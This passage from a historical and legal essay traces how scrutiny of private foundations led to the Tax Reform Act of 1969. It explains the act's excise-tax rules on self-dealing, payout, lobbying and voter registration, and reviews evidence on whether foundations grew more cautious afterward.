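The CIA's secret funding of private groups became a wider scandal in February 1967. Burke's *How Patman Expose Died* listed some of the foundations involved and the money they passed on, including $256,483 from the Independence Foundation of Boston to the National Student Association. Time's *Pandora's Cashbox* called the new outcry in Congress "curiously belated", since Patman had described the method two and a half years earlier. The scandal added to public suspicion of foundations, but Troyer's account of the 1969 law does not trace any of the law's provisions to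 it.

### What the Treasury found in 1965

Members of the Senate Finance Committee also had doubts about foundations. While working on the Revenue Act of 1964, they asked so many questions about foundations that the Treasury promised a full study to avoid delaying the bill. The act raised the limit on deductible gifts to most charities from 20 to 30 percent of a donor's income but left it at 20 percent for gifts to most foundations.

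The Treasury Department (1965) based its *Report on Private Foundations* on a survey of about 1,300 foundations, including every one with assets of $10 million or more. This was better evidence than Patman's because the Treasury had drawn a statistical sample and could estimate how common some practices were. It concluded that most foundations did their work without abusing the tax laws. Among a minority it found serious abuses, which it grouped under six headings:

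- **Self-dealing.** Donors borrowed from their foundations, rented property to them and traded assets with them. One foundation made its donor 29 loans in five years. He repaid each before the accounting year ended and borrowed some of the money again days later, so the loans never appeared on the balance sheet.
- **Delay in benefit to charity.** In 1962 about a quarter of foundations spent less on charity than their ordinary net income. One kept almost all of the $2 million it earned.
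- **Involvement in business.** Of the foundations surveyed, 109 owned at least a fifth of some company, and 40 owned a company outright. One controlled 26 corporations, including a large city newspaper and the biggest radio station in its state.
- **Family control of donated property.** Donors took deductions for giving away stock in companies they still controlled.
- **Unrelated financial dealings.** Some foundations borrowed heavily to buy investments, made loans as private favors or speculated in securities.
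- **Narrow management.** A donor's family could run a foundation indefinitely, with no outsider in a position to judge its work.

In one case, a donor gave his foundation stock worth about $500,000, but his children kept the right to buy it within ten years for about $700,000. Six years later, the stock was worth $5.5 million. The children bought it at the agreed price and gained about $4.8 million that would otherwise have belonged to the foundation.

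The Treasury's figures also cast doubt on the claim that foundations held companies for charity's benefit. Troyer reports that the surveyed foundations had 213 stakes of 20 percent or more in businesses, and about half of these produced no income in the survey year. Of the stakes of 50 percent or more, where the foundation could usually have demanded a dividend, over 70 percent produced no income.

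The Treasury proposed banning self-dealing, requiring a minimum annual payout and limiting a foundation's share of any unrelated business to 20 percent. It rejected Patman's proposal to limit how long foundations could exist and said the data gave little support to the claim that they held too much of the economy. Its report set aside the question of where education ends and propaganda begins, and it proposed no new limits on the causes a foundation could fund. Patman and Senator Albert Gore Sr., a Tennessee Democrat, attacked the report as too mild. Congress did not act on the main proposals for four years.

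### The Ford Foundation's contested grants

By 1968 Ford was the largest American foundation, with nearly $4 billion in assets, more than three times as much as Rockefeller. McGeorge Bundy had become its president in 1966 after five years as national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. He moved the foundation into civil rights, voter registration and school reform when all three were bitterly contested.

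In 1967 the Ford Foundation made a large grant to the Cleveland chapter of the Congress of Racial Equality to register voters. The chapter worked in heavily Black neighborhoods while Carl Stokes was running a close race for mayor. Stokes won and became the city's first Black mayor, and many people credited the registration drive. Ford also supported voter registration by the Southern Regional Council, and that support offended politicians across the South.

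That same year Bundy chaired a mayoral commission that proposed splitting New York City's school system into 30 to 60 districts. Ford meanwhile paid for three trial projects that gave parents and local leaders a say in running schools. One was in Ocean Hill-Brownsville, a mostly Black part of Brooklyn, where the new board tried to remove about 20 unionized teachers. The union responded with citywide strikes in the fall of 1968, one of which lasted five weeks. The conflict set many Black residents against a largely white union with many Jewish members.

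The grants that caused Ford the most embarrassment were small. In the summer of 1968, after Senator Robert Kennedy's assassination, the foundation gave eight of his former aides a total of about $131,000 for up to a year of travel and study. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *What a Long Strange Trip It's Been* puts the individual awards at $7,000 to $20,000. One recipient, Peter Edelman, planned to study community development in 25 countries. Ford said in a press release that such grants provided "leisure and freedom from immediate financial concerns", which made them sound like a reward for political service. The New York Times reported the grants on February 13, 1969, five days before the House hearings on foundations began.

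Congress had decided to hold those hearings for another reason. In January the outgoing Treasury secretary, Joseph Barr, had disclosed that 155 people with incomes above $200,000 had paid no federal income tax for 1967, including 21 with incomes above $1 million. The public was furious, and the House Ways and Means Committee promptly scheduled hearings on tax reform, with foundations as the first topic.

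### Three days of testimony in February 1969

Patman testified first, on February 18. He introduced a bill that would have taxed foundations at 20 percent of their gross income, barred them from owning more than 3 percent of any company's stock and made them spend all their net income each year. His main complaint was still that families used foundations to control companies, but he now also objected to foundations' involvement in politics. He cited the grants to Kennedy's aides and to CORE, and asked whether the giant foundations were "on the road to becoming political machines".

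Some of his other complaints were petty. He mocked a Mellon family foundation for paying for research on medieval tombstones in Bosnia and Herzegovina. He also objected that Rockefeller had spent $1.6 million in India and nothing in Arkansas, the state represented by the committee's chairman, Wilbur Mills.

The next day, John Rooney, a Brooklyn Democrat, gave the committee a more personal reason to worry. Frederick Richmond, a businessman who ran against him in 1968, had used his foundation to court voters. The foundation was tiny, with assets of about $175,000, and had made four grants totaling $11,000 to groups in Rooney's district. Richmond's campaign leaflets showed him with clergymen whose institutions had received the money. Rooney won anyway, but he warned the committee's members that the same thing would probably happen in their districts.

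Bundy appeared on the third day. When he defended the Kennedy grants as educational, John Byrnes of Wisconsin, the committee's senior Republican, said they looked more like severance pay. Bundy also testified that Ford had never considered how a registration drive might affect the election of any particular candidate, and Fishman reports that members did not believe him. One member said afterward that he had arrived friendly to foundations and left thinking they would "have to be brought down a peg". Bundy later blamed tiredness and concluded that a witness before Congress should above all be "good humored".

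Other witnesses hurt the foundations' case. John D. Rockefeller III mentioned that his charitable gifts had been large enough since 1961 to free him from all income tax, though he had voluntarily paid between 5 and 10 percent. This was damaging, coming a month after Barr's disclosure. Troyer, who attended the hearings and testified, recalled that witness after witness refused to admit that anything was seriously wrong, and that the committee grew more hostile each time.

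Another scandal followed in the spring, when it came out that Supreme Court Justice Abe Fortas had accepted a lifetime retainer of $20,000 a year from the family foundation of a financier who later went to prison. Fortas resigned in May. Justice William O. Douglas had been taking $12,000 a year as president of another foundation. On May 8 Senator John Williams, a Delaware Republican, introduced a bill to end the tax exemption of any foundation that paid or hired a public official, and to tax the official's income from it at 100 percent. The Senate Finance Committee's *Improper Payments by Private Foundations to Government Officials* (1969) records the hearing on June 4, at which Bundy testified again. The bill covered only elected officials and senior appointees, so it would have applied to the justices but not to Kennedy's aides.

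### How the House and Senate bargained

In August, the House approved a tax reform bill that was harsher than foundation leaders had expected. It adopted the Treasury's main proposals, placed new restrictions on what foundations could fund and taxed their investment income at 7.5 percent. The House committee called the tax partly a user fee for closer supervision, but the money would go into general revenue. The bill also defined private foundations broadly. According to *Foundation Tax Issues* (1969), a report on the committee's final decisions, the definition included groups that carried out their own work, such as the Urban Coalition and the Brookings Institution.

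Foundations had few allies in the Senate. Labor leaders in the AFL-CIO saw them as tax shelters, opponents of the Vietnam War remembered Bundy's part in expanding it, and state universities resented how much foundation money went to elite private colleges. The Nixon administration was divided. Assistant Treasury Secretary Edwin Cohen sided with the critics, while Robert Finch, the secretary of health, education and welfare, warned publicly that the House bill might destroy American foundations.

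The Senate cut the investment tax sharply, but negotiators for the two chambers set it at 4 percent, about half the House rate. The biggest fight was over how long a foundation could exist. Gore wanted a 25-year limit, but the Finance Committee agreed instead that a foundation should lose its tax benefits after 40 years unless it became a public charity. Senator Walter Mondale, a Minnesota Democrat, led the floor opposition to the limit, which the Senate rejected 69 to 15 on December 5. Both chambers approved the final bill on December 22, by 381 to 2 in the House and 71 to 6 in the Senate, and Nixon signed it on December 30.

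### Was Congress punishing Bundy and Ford?

Kai Bird's biography of Bundy and his brother gives the popular account, that Congress proceeded "to punish Bundy" by enacting the 4 percent tax and the other restrictions. Troyer calls this a myth based on a little truth. He argues that the core of the law was a response to financial abuses that the government had been documenting since 1950.

Troyer acknowledges that he may be biased, since he helped write the Treasury report and the law vindicated much of it. He also relied on conversations with congressional staff in 1969 to link particular grants to particular rules, because the official explanation of the law named nobody. But his main point does not depend on his memory, because anyone can compare the law with the Treasury's published proposals.

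| Provision of the 1969 law | Proposed by the Treasury in 1965? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on self-dealing | Yes | Financial abuses |
| Minimum payout | Yes | Financial abuses |
| Limit on business holdings | Yes | Financial abuses |
| Curb on risky investments | Yes | Financial abuses |
| Restrictions on grants to individuals | No | Ford's grants to Kennedy's aides |
| Restrictions on voter registration grants | No | Ford's grant to Cleveland CORE |
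| Ban on spending to influence elections | No | Richmond's campaign against Rooney |
| Expenditure responsibility | No | Careless accounting by Ford's grantees in Ocean Hill-Brownsville |
| Stricter limit on lobbying | No | Partly the Ocean Hill-Brownsville grants |
| Tax on investment income | No | General distrust of foundations |
| Smaller deduction for gifts of appreciated property | No | General distrust of foundations |

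Troyer is right about the financial rules. The House had passed versions of several of them in 1950, and the Treasury finished its report the year before Bundy joined Ford. Between 1965 and 1969, Treasury and congressional staff also worked out the law's system of penalties. Congress would probably have enacted much of this whenever it took up tax reform, which it did in 1969 because of the anger over untaxed millionaires.

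The popular account better explains the rules about what foundations could fund. The Treasury had not asked for these rules, and most of them closely match grants that members had questioned Bundy about. But Ford was not the only cause. Rooney's complaint concerned a different foundation, and members had reason to stop rivals from campaigning with tax-exempt money regardless of Bundy's testimony.

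The cause of the tax on investment income is less clear. Bundy's manner may have made the House committee more willing to impose it, but Patman had proposed a much higher tax two days before Bundy spoke. Troyer himself thinks the tax had no rational basis and came from a distrust of foundations that had been building for years. The vote on the 40-year limit also suggests that most senators did not mainly want to punish Ford, since they refused by more than four to one to end its tax benefits.

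Race also mattered, though arguments over Bundy's manners can obscure this. Ford's grants had helped Black citizens to register and to gain some control of their schools, and Southern Democrats held many of the most powerful posts in Congress. Whitney Young, head of the National Urban League, a civil rights organization, told the Finance Committee that the bill seemed designed "as much to intimidate as to legislate". He said the rules were changing just as Black Americans were about to benefit from foundation money. His objection explains the voter registration rule much better than the ban on self-dealing, which had nothing to do with civil rights. The registration rule grew out of a grant to a Black civil rights group in a city that then elected a Black mayor. Young also said, months before the bill became law, that there was already some evidence that foundations were becoming more cautious.

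## The rules the Tax Reform Act of 1969 imposed

The 1969 act added chapter 42 to the tax code. Its first six sections, 4940 to 4945, still set the main rules for private foundations. Section 4940 is an ordinary tax on investment income, while the other five use taxes as penalties. Congress wanted penalties that the IRS would actually use. Before the act, the usual sanction was loss of exemption, which congressional staff thought was often ineffective or too harsh.

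Each penalty has two stages. An initial tax applies to the forbidden act, and a second, usually much larger tax applies if nobody corrects the act in time. A foundation manager can also owe tax personally under the sections on self-dealing, risky investments and taxable expenditures. "Manager" means an officer, director or trustee, or an employee with authority over the decision. Congress doubled the initial rates in 2006 but did not change the second-stage rates.

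| Section | Forbidden act | Initial tax, 1969 | Initial tax now | Further tax if not corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4941 | Self-dealing | 5% a year, paid by the insider | 10% a year | 200% |
| 4942 | Paying out too little | 15% of the shortfall | 30% | 100% |
| 4943 | Owning too much of a business | 5% of the excess holding | 10% | 200% |
| 4944 | Investments that endanger the charitable purpose | 5% a year | 10% a year | 25% |
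| 4945 | Taxable expenditures | 10% of the spending | 20% | 100% |

Section 507 adds a far heavier penalty to these. A foundation that breaks the rules willfully and repeatedly, or once willfully and flagrantly, can lose its status and owe a termination tax. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Tax Reform Act of 1969* (1969), this tax is the lower of the foundation's net assets and all the tax benefits that it and its large donors have received since 1913, with interest. For an old foundation, those benefits could easily exceed the endowment, so the tax could take everything, while ordinary revocation would cost it some income tax each year. The IRS can waive the termination tax if the foundation gives all its assets to established public charities.

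### The tax on investment income

Section 4940 originally taxed a foundation's net investment income at 4 percent. That income consists of interest, dividends, rents, royalties and capital gains, minus the cost of earning them. Unlike the other rules, the tax was not aimed at a particular abuse. *The 1969 Private Foundation Law* recounts that Congress earmarked the revenue for IRS oversight of exempt organizations in 1974, never appropriated the money for that purpose, and repealed the earmark in 1998.

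Congress cut the rate to 2 percent in 1978 and later let some foundations pay 1 percent if they increased their giving. The Internal Revenue Code's *Excise tax based on investment income* now sets a single rate of 1.39 percent, and the Senate dropped a 2025 House proposal to raise it sharply for the largest foundations. A foundation owes this tax whatever it funds, so the tax leaves less money for grants but gives foundations no reason to avoid controversial ones.

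### The four financial rules

**Self-dealing (section 4941).** The 1950 law's test of "reasonable" terms had proved hard to enforce, so Congress replaced it with a nearly complete ban on sales, leases and loans between a foundation and its insiders: large donors, managers, their families and companies they control. The ban applies even when the deal favors the foundation. Insiders may still make interest-free loans to the foundation for its charitable work, and the foundation may pay them reasonable fees for necessary personal services. The initial tax is now 10 percent of the amount involved for each year.

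The section also covers most payments to government officials, a provision that followed the revelations about Justices Fortas and Douglas. A foundation may agree to hire an official only if that person is leaving government within 90 days.

**Minimum payout (section 4942).** Under the old law, a foundation whose investments produced no income did not have to give anything away. The 1969 act required it to distribute either its net income or a fixed share of its investment assets, whichever was higher. That share started at 6 percent and would then move with interest rates. Congress fixed it at 5 percent in 1976 and dropped the income test in 1981. A foundation with $100 million in investments must now distribute about $5 million for each year by the end of the following year. Grants and reasonable administrative costs count toward the total.

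Under this rule, a frightened foundation cannot stop giving and wait for a friendlier Congress. If it drops a civil rights group, it must spend the money on something else, such as a hospital. A chilling effect may therefore change which groups appear in its records while hardly changing its total giving.

**Business holdings (section 4943).** To stop families from using foundations to control companies, the act limited a foundation and its insiders to a combined 20 percent of a company's voting stock. If the donor's family owns 15 percent, the foundation can own up to 5 percent. The limit rises to 35 percent if outsiders clearly control the company, and a foundation may always hold up to 2 percent. Congress gave foundations that already exceeded the limit 10 to 20 years to sell the excess, depending on the size of the stake. A foundation that exceeds the limit because of a gift generally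 has five years to sell. These limits remain, but since 2018 a foundation has been able to own all of a business that gives all its profits to charity and is not run by the donor's family.

**Risky investments (section 4944).** A few foundations had speculated in securities and commodities. The act taxed any investment that would "jeopardize the carrying out" of a foundation's purposes, but it did not list forbidden investments. Under Treasury regulations, an investment fails this test if managers did not use ordinary care and prudence in making it. Some practices, including short selling and trading on borrowed money, receive close scrutiny. The section exempts program-related investments, which a foundation makes mainly to advance its charitable work, such as a low-interest loan to a housing group.

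### Taxable expenditures

Section 4945 governs what foundations may fund. It taxes five kinds of spending:

- attempts to influence legislation;
- attempts to influence a particular election, and most voter registration drives;
- grants to individuals for travel or study, unless the IRS has approved the selection procedure;
- grants to organizations other than public charities, unless the foundation exercises expenditure responsibility;
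- spending for any purpose that is not charitable.

The earlier law had only barred charities from making lobbying a "substantial part" of their activities. Fishman points out that this favored large foundations, which could spend a good deal on lobbying before it became substantial. Others could ignore the limit because they knew the IRS was unlikely to revoke their exemption. The 1969 act removed the allowance for foundations, so even $1 of lobbying is now taxable.

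Congressional staff defended this strictness by describing foundations as "stewards of public trusts" (reprinted in Philanthropy Daily). They reasoned that a donor may spend his own money on politics, but that money given to a foundation is no longer his. The same reasoning would apply to public charities, yet they kept their right to lobby. In 1976 Congress let them choose a numerical limit on their lobbying spending, set on a sliding scale up to $1 million a year, and deliberately excluded private foundations from this option.

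### What counts as lobbying, and what does not

The statute defines lobbying broadly, as any attempt to influence legislation by affecting public opinion or by communicating with legislators, their staff or other officials who help write the law.

The regulations make the Act's restriction on lobbying much narrower. A message to a legislator is lobbying if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. A message to the public usually counts only if it also urges people to act, for example by calling their senator. "Legislation" includes bills in Congress and state legislatures, city ordinances and ballot measures. It does not include agency rules, court decisions or the decisions of school boards. A foundation may therefore pay a group to comment on a proposed regulation or to challenge a statute in court.

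Three exceptions in the 1969 act permit other work related to legislation. A foundation may publish nonpartisan analysis or research. It may give technical advice to a legislative committee or government body that asks for it in writing. It may also lobby on bills that could affect its own existence, powers or tax exemption.

Under the regulations, nonpartisan research may reach a firm conclusion and even support a pending bill, as long as it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own conclusions. It cannot directly urge readers to contact legislators, and the foundation cannot send it only to people on one side of the issue. For example, a foundation could pay for a report that finds a state's prison sentences too long and recommends a bill to shorten them. The exception would not cover the report if its last page asked readers to phone the governor about signing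 the bill.

A foundation may also make a general support grant to a public charity, even one that lobbies regularly, without owing tax on it, provided that the foundation does not earmark the money for lobbying. Earmarking means a written or oral agreement that the charity will use the grant for a specific purpose. The foundation does not have to trace the money or make the charity promise not to lobby with it.

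### A $1 million grant earmarked for lobbying

If a foundation gives a charity $1 million on the condition that it spend all the money urging Congress to pass a bill, the whole grant is a taxable expenditure because none of the exceptions applies. The current rates and limits come from the Internal Revenue Code's *Taxes on taxable expenditures* and the parts of section 4945 that Congress has not changed since 1969.

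| Who pays | Rate | Before the cap | Tax owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foundation, at first | 20% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Managers who knowingly approved the grant | 5% | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| The foundation, if it does not correct the grant | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Managers who refuse to correct it | 50% | $500,000 | $20,000 |

The foundation could therefore owe $1.2 million in tax on top of the $1 million it gave away. The caps on managers' taxes apply to the grant as a whole, so five trustees who approved it would owe $10,000 between them, not $10,000 each. A separate penalty can double all these taxes if the violation was willful and flagrant.

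To correct the grant, the foundation must recover as much of the money as it can. If the charity has already spent the money, the foundation must take other steps, such as withholding later payments. It can still avoid the 100 percent tax if it corrects the grant within a limited period after the IRS sends formal notice. The IRS may also forgive the initial $200,000 tax if the foundation had reasonable cause for its mistake and has corrected it. A foundation that wrote lobbying into the grant agreement would find reasonable cause hard to show.

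Managers are also protected if they give a lawyer all the facts and rely on a reasoned written opinion that the grant is lawful. They then ordinarily owe nothing, even if the lawyer turns out to be wrong. This makes contested grants safer for managers, but it also gives lawyers great influence over those grants, because managers may drop a legal grant if their lawyer will not write the opinion.

### A $1 million project that includes $200,000 of lobbying

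Suppose a public charity plans a one-year clean water project with a budget of $1 million, including $800,000 for research and public education and $200,000 for lobbying. A foundation wants to fund this project in particular.

Section 53.4945-2 of the Treasury regulations allows it to give up to the amount budgeted for everything except lobbying:

$1,000,000 − $200,000 = $800,000

Two conditions apply. The foundation must not earmark any of its grant for lobbying, and its grants to the project for that year must not total more than $800,000. The foundation may rely on a budget signed by one of the charity's officers unless it has reason to doubt the figures. If the charity later spends $250,000 on lobbying, the foundation owes no tax on a grant it made in good faith, but it should examine the charity's next budget more closely.

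If the foundation gave $900,000, only the extra $100,000 would be a taxable expenditure. The initial tax would be $20,000 for the foundation and up to $5,000 for managers who knew the grant was over the limit.

The regulations count each foundation's grants separately. Two foundations could give $500,000 each and cover the entire budget, including the lobbying, and neither would owe tax. Because money is interchangeable within a project, the regulations use a test that a foundation can apply before it makes the grant, even though the result may look like a loophole.

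The charity must still obey its own lobbying limit. If it has chosen the 1976 sliding scale, it can spend $200,000 a year on lobbying only if its total charitable spending that year is at least $1.25 million.

### Elections and voter registration

A foundation may not spend anything to influence a particular election. It may fund a voter registration drive only through a charity that meets conditions Congress wrote after Ford's grant in Cleveland. The charity must be nonpartisan, work in at least five states and stay active across more than one election period. It must spend nearly all its income on its own work and get no more than a quarter of its support from any one exempt organization. Donors cannot restrict registration money to a particular state or city, or to only one election period.

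A drive in one city before one mayoral race fails this test even if the organizers never mention a candidate. The rule is unusually clear, but it also prevents much honest work. A local group that registers voters of every party in one county cannot receive a foundation grant for that purpose. The foundation can still give the group general support or earmark money for nonpartisan voter education or getting registered voters to the polls, because this restriction in section 4945 covers only registration drives.

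### Grants to individuals

The act allows foundations to award fellowships, but they must choose recipients in an "objective and nondiscriminatory" way, under a procedure that the IRS has approved in advance. The grant must also be a scholarship at a school or college, a prize open to the general public, or support for a specific result such as a report or a new skill. Ford's awards to Robert Kennedy's former aides might have qualified as support for a specific result, since some recipients had study plans. But it is hard to see how Ford could have defended its choice of eight people from one senator's circle as objective.

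The IRS approves the procedure once, not each recipient. If the IRS does not reply within 45 days, the foundation may treat the procedure as approved until it hears otherwise. A foundation can avoid the process by funding a public charity that picks its own fellows, if the foundation has no say in the choice.

### Expenditure responsibility

A foundation needs no special procedure to fund most public charities. When it funds another private foundation, a 501(c)(4) organization, a business or many foreign groups, it must take on "expenditure responsibility". This means it must make reasonable efforts to see that the recipient spends the grant only for its stated purpose, get full reports on the spending, and submit its own reports to the IRS.

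This means investigating the recipient beforehand, signing a written agreement that bars lobbying and election work, and collecting a report each year. Under the regulations, a foundation is "not an insurer" of what its grantee does. If the grantee misuses the money, the foundation can avoid the tax by trying to recover the money and withholding further payments until the grantee assures it that the misuse won't happen again.

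A foundation that meets these duties can pay a 501(c)(4) group for charitable work such as research, even if the group also lobbies. But the duties take about as much staff time for a $20,000 grant as for a $2 million one, so small or new organizations without their own charitable status are the most likely to miss out on grants. This effect comes from the work of complying with the rule and would exist even if nobody feared the government.

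### Clear rules and vague threats

A clear rule lets a funder grant as much as the law allows. In the clean water example, a foundation that gives $800,000 instead of $900,000 is complying with the law. If it gives nothing because the word "lobbying" appears in the budget, it withholds $800,000 that it could lawfully have given, and if it does so out of fear of the IRS or Congress, that $800,000 is the size of the chilling effect.

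Most of the 1969 rules are clear, and Congress deliberately made the financial ones so. The tax on investment income, the payout requirement and the limit on business holdings are all defined by numbers. The ban on self-dealing leaves little to judgment. The voter registration test is based on the number of states, and a foundation can ask the IRS to approve its fellowship procedure before making any awards. Expenditure responsibility is burdensome, but the steps are listed.

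The rule on risky investments is vague but has little to do with controversial causes, for which two other standards matter more. Whether a statement tries to influence an election can depend on its timing, audience and wording. The act also does not define the "willful and flagrant" conduct that can trigger the termination tax. A foundation that takes legal advice has a tiny chance of incurring that tax, but trustees may take the risk seriously because the tax could end the institution.

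The lobbying rule was vague at first but is now fairly clear. In 1969 foundations had only the statute, which taxed attempts to affect the opinion of "any segment" of the public and did not explain what nonpartisan research was. A cautious reader could have thought the tax covered almost any study of a disputed public question. The Treasury issued final regulations in October 1972 and put the project budget test into its present form only in 1990. In 1970 a foundation could reasonably say it avoided such projects because it did not know where the limit was, but one that avoids them today either has not read the regulations or fears something else.

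One such fear is of being audited. A clear rule cannot prevent an audit, which is costly even for a foundation with good records. Audits became much more common after 1969, and Troyer writes that they consistently found high levels of compliance. In the Senate Finance Committee's *Private Foundations* (1973), Robert Goheen, chairman of the Council on Foundations, described a "marked extension and intensification" of IRS supervision. In the law's first years, foundations therefore faced both an unclear lobbying rule and a more active IRS.

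## Whether foundations retreated after 1969

In October 1973 a new Senate subcommittee on foundations, chaired by the Indiana Democrat Vance Hartke, held two days of panels on how the law was working. The act had been in effect for almost four years, but the final lobbying regulations for only about one. In their written statements, which appear in the Senate Finance Committee's *The Role of Foundations Today* (1973), the panelists disagreed about how cautious foundations had become and whether they needed to be.

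### What witnesses told the Senate in 1973

Carl Holman, president of the National Urban Coalition, made the harshest charge. His group worked on the problems of cities and relied partly on foundation money. He said the act had increased uncertainty and caution, "sometimes bordering on cowardice, among a great many foundations", and that some now supported only the safest causes. He also credited the act with making foundations spend and disclose more.

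Holman did not name a foundation that had turned timid or a grant that one had refused to make. He also had an older complaint, unrelated to Congress, that foundations tended to back a possible answer to a serious problem briefly, then abandon it before it could be shown to work. A group that lost its funding this way in 1971 could easily have blamed the new law.

George Webster, a Washington lawyer who advised nonprofits, said the main effect of the act was "much greater caution". He saw it especially in grants to individuals and to other foundations, and doubted that all of it was necessary. But he complained that many IRS field agents lacked training, raised points that were not real problems and dragged out audits. If he was right, a foundation could have good reason to avoid a lawful grant.

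Howard Dressner, the Ford Foundation's general counsel, gave the most specific testimony. He said that some foundations had reduced their grants to individuals because of the new procedures, and he understood that a few had stopped them altogether. The act had also reclassified some research organizations as private foundations, even though they made almost no grants. Foundations that funded them now had to exercise expenditure responsibility, and some stopped funding them to avoid the work. Ford continued to fund both individuals and these organizations.

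Dressner's examples are more about paperwork than fear. Ford had lawyers and accountants on staff, but a foundation without them could find the same grant too expensive to administer. Dressner hoped foundations would not avoid research on pending legislation "in the interests of playing it safe", but he did not testify that they had.

Robert Goheen of the Council on Foundations, the most optimistic witness, told the senators that the "doomsayers" who had expected the act to destroy grantmaking foundations were wrong. He cited nearly $25 million in recent grants in the subcommittee members' own states. These grants supported programs against racism and family planning clinics, but also the Girl Scouts, 4-H Clubs and YMCAs, so the total cannot show whether foundations had become more timid. Goheen also reported that many of his members worried about the "potentially stifling effect" of the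 rules on what they could fund, and that IRS spending on foundation audits had risen from $1.6 million in 1968 to $12.9 million in 1972.

Malcolm Stein, who had worked on tax policy at the Treasury from 1969 to 1971, offered an explanation that fits most of this testimony. He said the statute's unclear wording and harsh penalties had deterred foundations from acting in gray areas, but the final regulations had since removed much of the uncertainty, and complaints had fallen considerably over the previous two years. As a former Treasury official, Stein had reason to view its regulations favorably. Still, his account would explain why people remembered the early 1970s as a fearful time, even if the fear did not last. In *The Case Against Foundations*, Branch conveyed some of that early fear by comparing the mood to the pressure on the television networks.

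### Closures, new foundations and total giving

Nobody had complete figures on how many foundations had opened or closed since the act. John Simon, a Yale law professor and president of the Taconic Foundation, compiled partial figures from IRS notices and state records.

| Simon's measure | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent foundation closures in IRS notices for May | 11 in 1968, 23 in 1969 | 29 in 1970, 31 in 1971, 55 in 1972, 74 in 1973 |
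| Foundations dissolved with New York State's consent | 28 in 1969 | 76 in 1970, 91 in 1971 |
| Apparent new foundations in the IRS list for January and February | 433 in 1969 | 181 in 1973 |

The closures probably mattered less than the table suggests. The May count had already doubled by 1969, seven months before Congress passed the act. The Council on Foundations estimated that 624 foundations appeared in termination notices in the first eight months of 1973, about 2 percent of the roughly 31,000 grantmaking foundations that then existed. Many of those that closed seem to have been small. Twenty community foundations, which are public charities that pool many donors' gifts for one area, took in the assets of 91 dissolving private foundations. Those assets came to just over $60 million, or about $660,000 per private foundation, and the money stayed in charity.

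The fall in new foundations was steeper and probably lasted longer. Simon mainly blamed two provisions. One made the tax terms for giving appreciated shares to a foundation less favorable than for giving them to other charities, and such gifts had made up about 80 percent of what the larger foundations received. The other limited business holdings, which discouraged people whose wealth was in a family company from creating foundations. In one survey, 13 lawyers and accountants who represented 256 foundations said they would have recommended creating only a quarter of them under the new law.

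None of this is evidence of a chilling effect, because a donor who wanted to pay for hospital wings faced the same tax terms as one who wanted to pay for civil rights lawsuits. But Simon saw an indirect danger to unpopular causes. Only about 350 foundations had assets above $10 million, and only a handful of them might work in any one field or region, so an applicant turned down by one might have nowhere else to apply. With fewer new foundations, each existing one would have more power over which ideas got money, and its caution would do more damage.

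Total foundation giving kept rising, from about $820 million in 1963 to $2.2 billion in 1972, according to Goheen. *Private Foundations and the Tax Reform Act of 1969* (Wadsworth, 1975) reported $2.36 billion for 1973. Wadsworth, who directed the Cleveland Foundation, credited the payout rule with an appreciable increase in giving. Because of that rule, the kinds of grants foundations made are better evidence of caution than the total.

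Goheen's figures are evidence against a general retreat. Welfare agencies' share of foundation giving had risen by 3 to 4 percentage points since the mid-1960s, while the shares for education and international work had fallen. Grants concerned with inner cities and minority groups in particular had increased. But these categories are broad. A tenants' union and a scholarship fund could both count as help for minorities, so a foundation could have switched from funding the union to funding scholarships without changing the figures.

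### Did foundations steer movements instead of leaving them?

Many scholars of social movements conclude that foundations kept funding movements but favored professional, moderate organizations over protest groups. In this account, protest alarms or inspires wealthy funders, who then look for organizations with accountants, experienced managers and respectable boards. Those organizations grow, while groups that depend on volunteers and confrontation do not. Over time, the movement puts more effort into whatever foundations will pay for.

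J. Craig Jenkins and Abigail Halcli studied foundation support for movements from 1953 to 1990 and concluded that it was "overwhelmingly reactive to indigenous protest activism" (quoted in *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement*). If foundation money follows protest, grants to a movement will tend to fall as its protests fade, whatever Congress does. The great wave of civil rights demonstrations was over by the early 1970s, so some decline in money for protest groups was likely even without the act. A simple comparison of grants before and after 1969 is therefore not a reliable measure of the act's effect.

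The Rockefeller Archive Center's history of Ford's civil rights grants draws on several studies that support the steering argument. Herbert Haines found that as press coverage of militant action grew in the 1960s, donors of all kinds gave more money to Black organizations, especially moderate ones. Karen Ferguson argued that American liberals, including Ford, wanted to "domesticate black power". Megan Ming Francis used the term "movement capture" for an earlier case, in which the Garland Fund's money shifted the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) from fighting lynching toward education between the 1920s and the 1940s, long before the 1969 rules.

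Ford's documents also show that it preferred moderation before the 1969 act. In 1965 its program officer Christopher Edley visited Martin Luther King's organization, the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, and judged that none of them could provide steady leadership for the movement. He hoped Ford could reduce the influence of "the man in the street". A 1967 staff paper proposed helping militant groups to design "rational, goal-oriented programs of constructive action". Ford's grant to Cleveland CORE that year, which caused it much trouble, came from this wish to moderate militant groups.

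HistPhil's *Movement Capture and the Long Arc of the Black Freedom Struggle* (2020) describes something similar in Ford's Gray Areas program, an antipoverty effort of the early 1960s. Funders backed grassroots action but soon scaled it back when communities demanded resources and power. They moved money to mainstream organizations such as community development corporations, which build housing and businesses in poor neighborhoods.

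The 1969 act cannot have created this preference, but it probably strengthened it, because expenditure responsibility made small groups without charitable status more expensive to fund. The word "moderate" can mislead, since a foundation could avoid street protest and still be deeply involved in controversy. The National Urban League, which worked on jobs and housing, received by far the most Ford Foundation money of any civil rights group between 1965 and 1970, and opponents of civil rights still threatened to boycott Ford cars.

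It is harder to prove that steering by foundations changed the movements. A protest group may have declined because its members quarreled or its demands became law, and a well-run organization may have attracted grants because it was already succeeding. In *Foundations of Feminism*, Goss (2007) used data on nearly 6,500 foundation grants to examine which of the women's movement's claims foundations helped to sustain between the 1960s and the 1980s. Much of the movement's growth came after 1969, so foundations were choosing among new groups seeking grants during their supposed retreat.

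### The case that the intimidation is a legend

The historian Stanley Katz expressed the usual view of 1969 when he wrote that the backlash against Ford made the major foundations "ostentatiously careful about taking strong positions on matters of political contention". The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that criticizes liberal philanthropy, disputes this in a four-part history. It calls the hearings "little more than a speed bump" and argues that large foundations kept funding political change.

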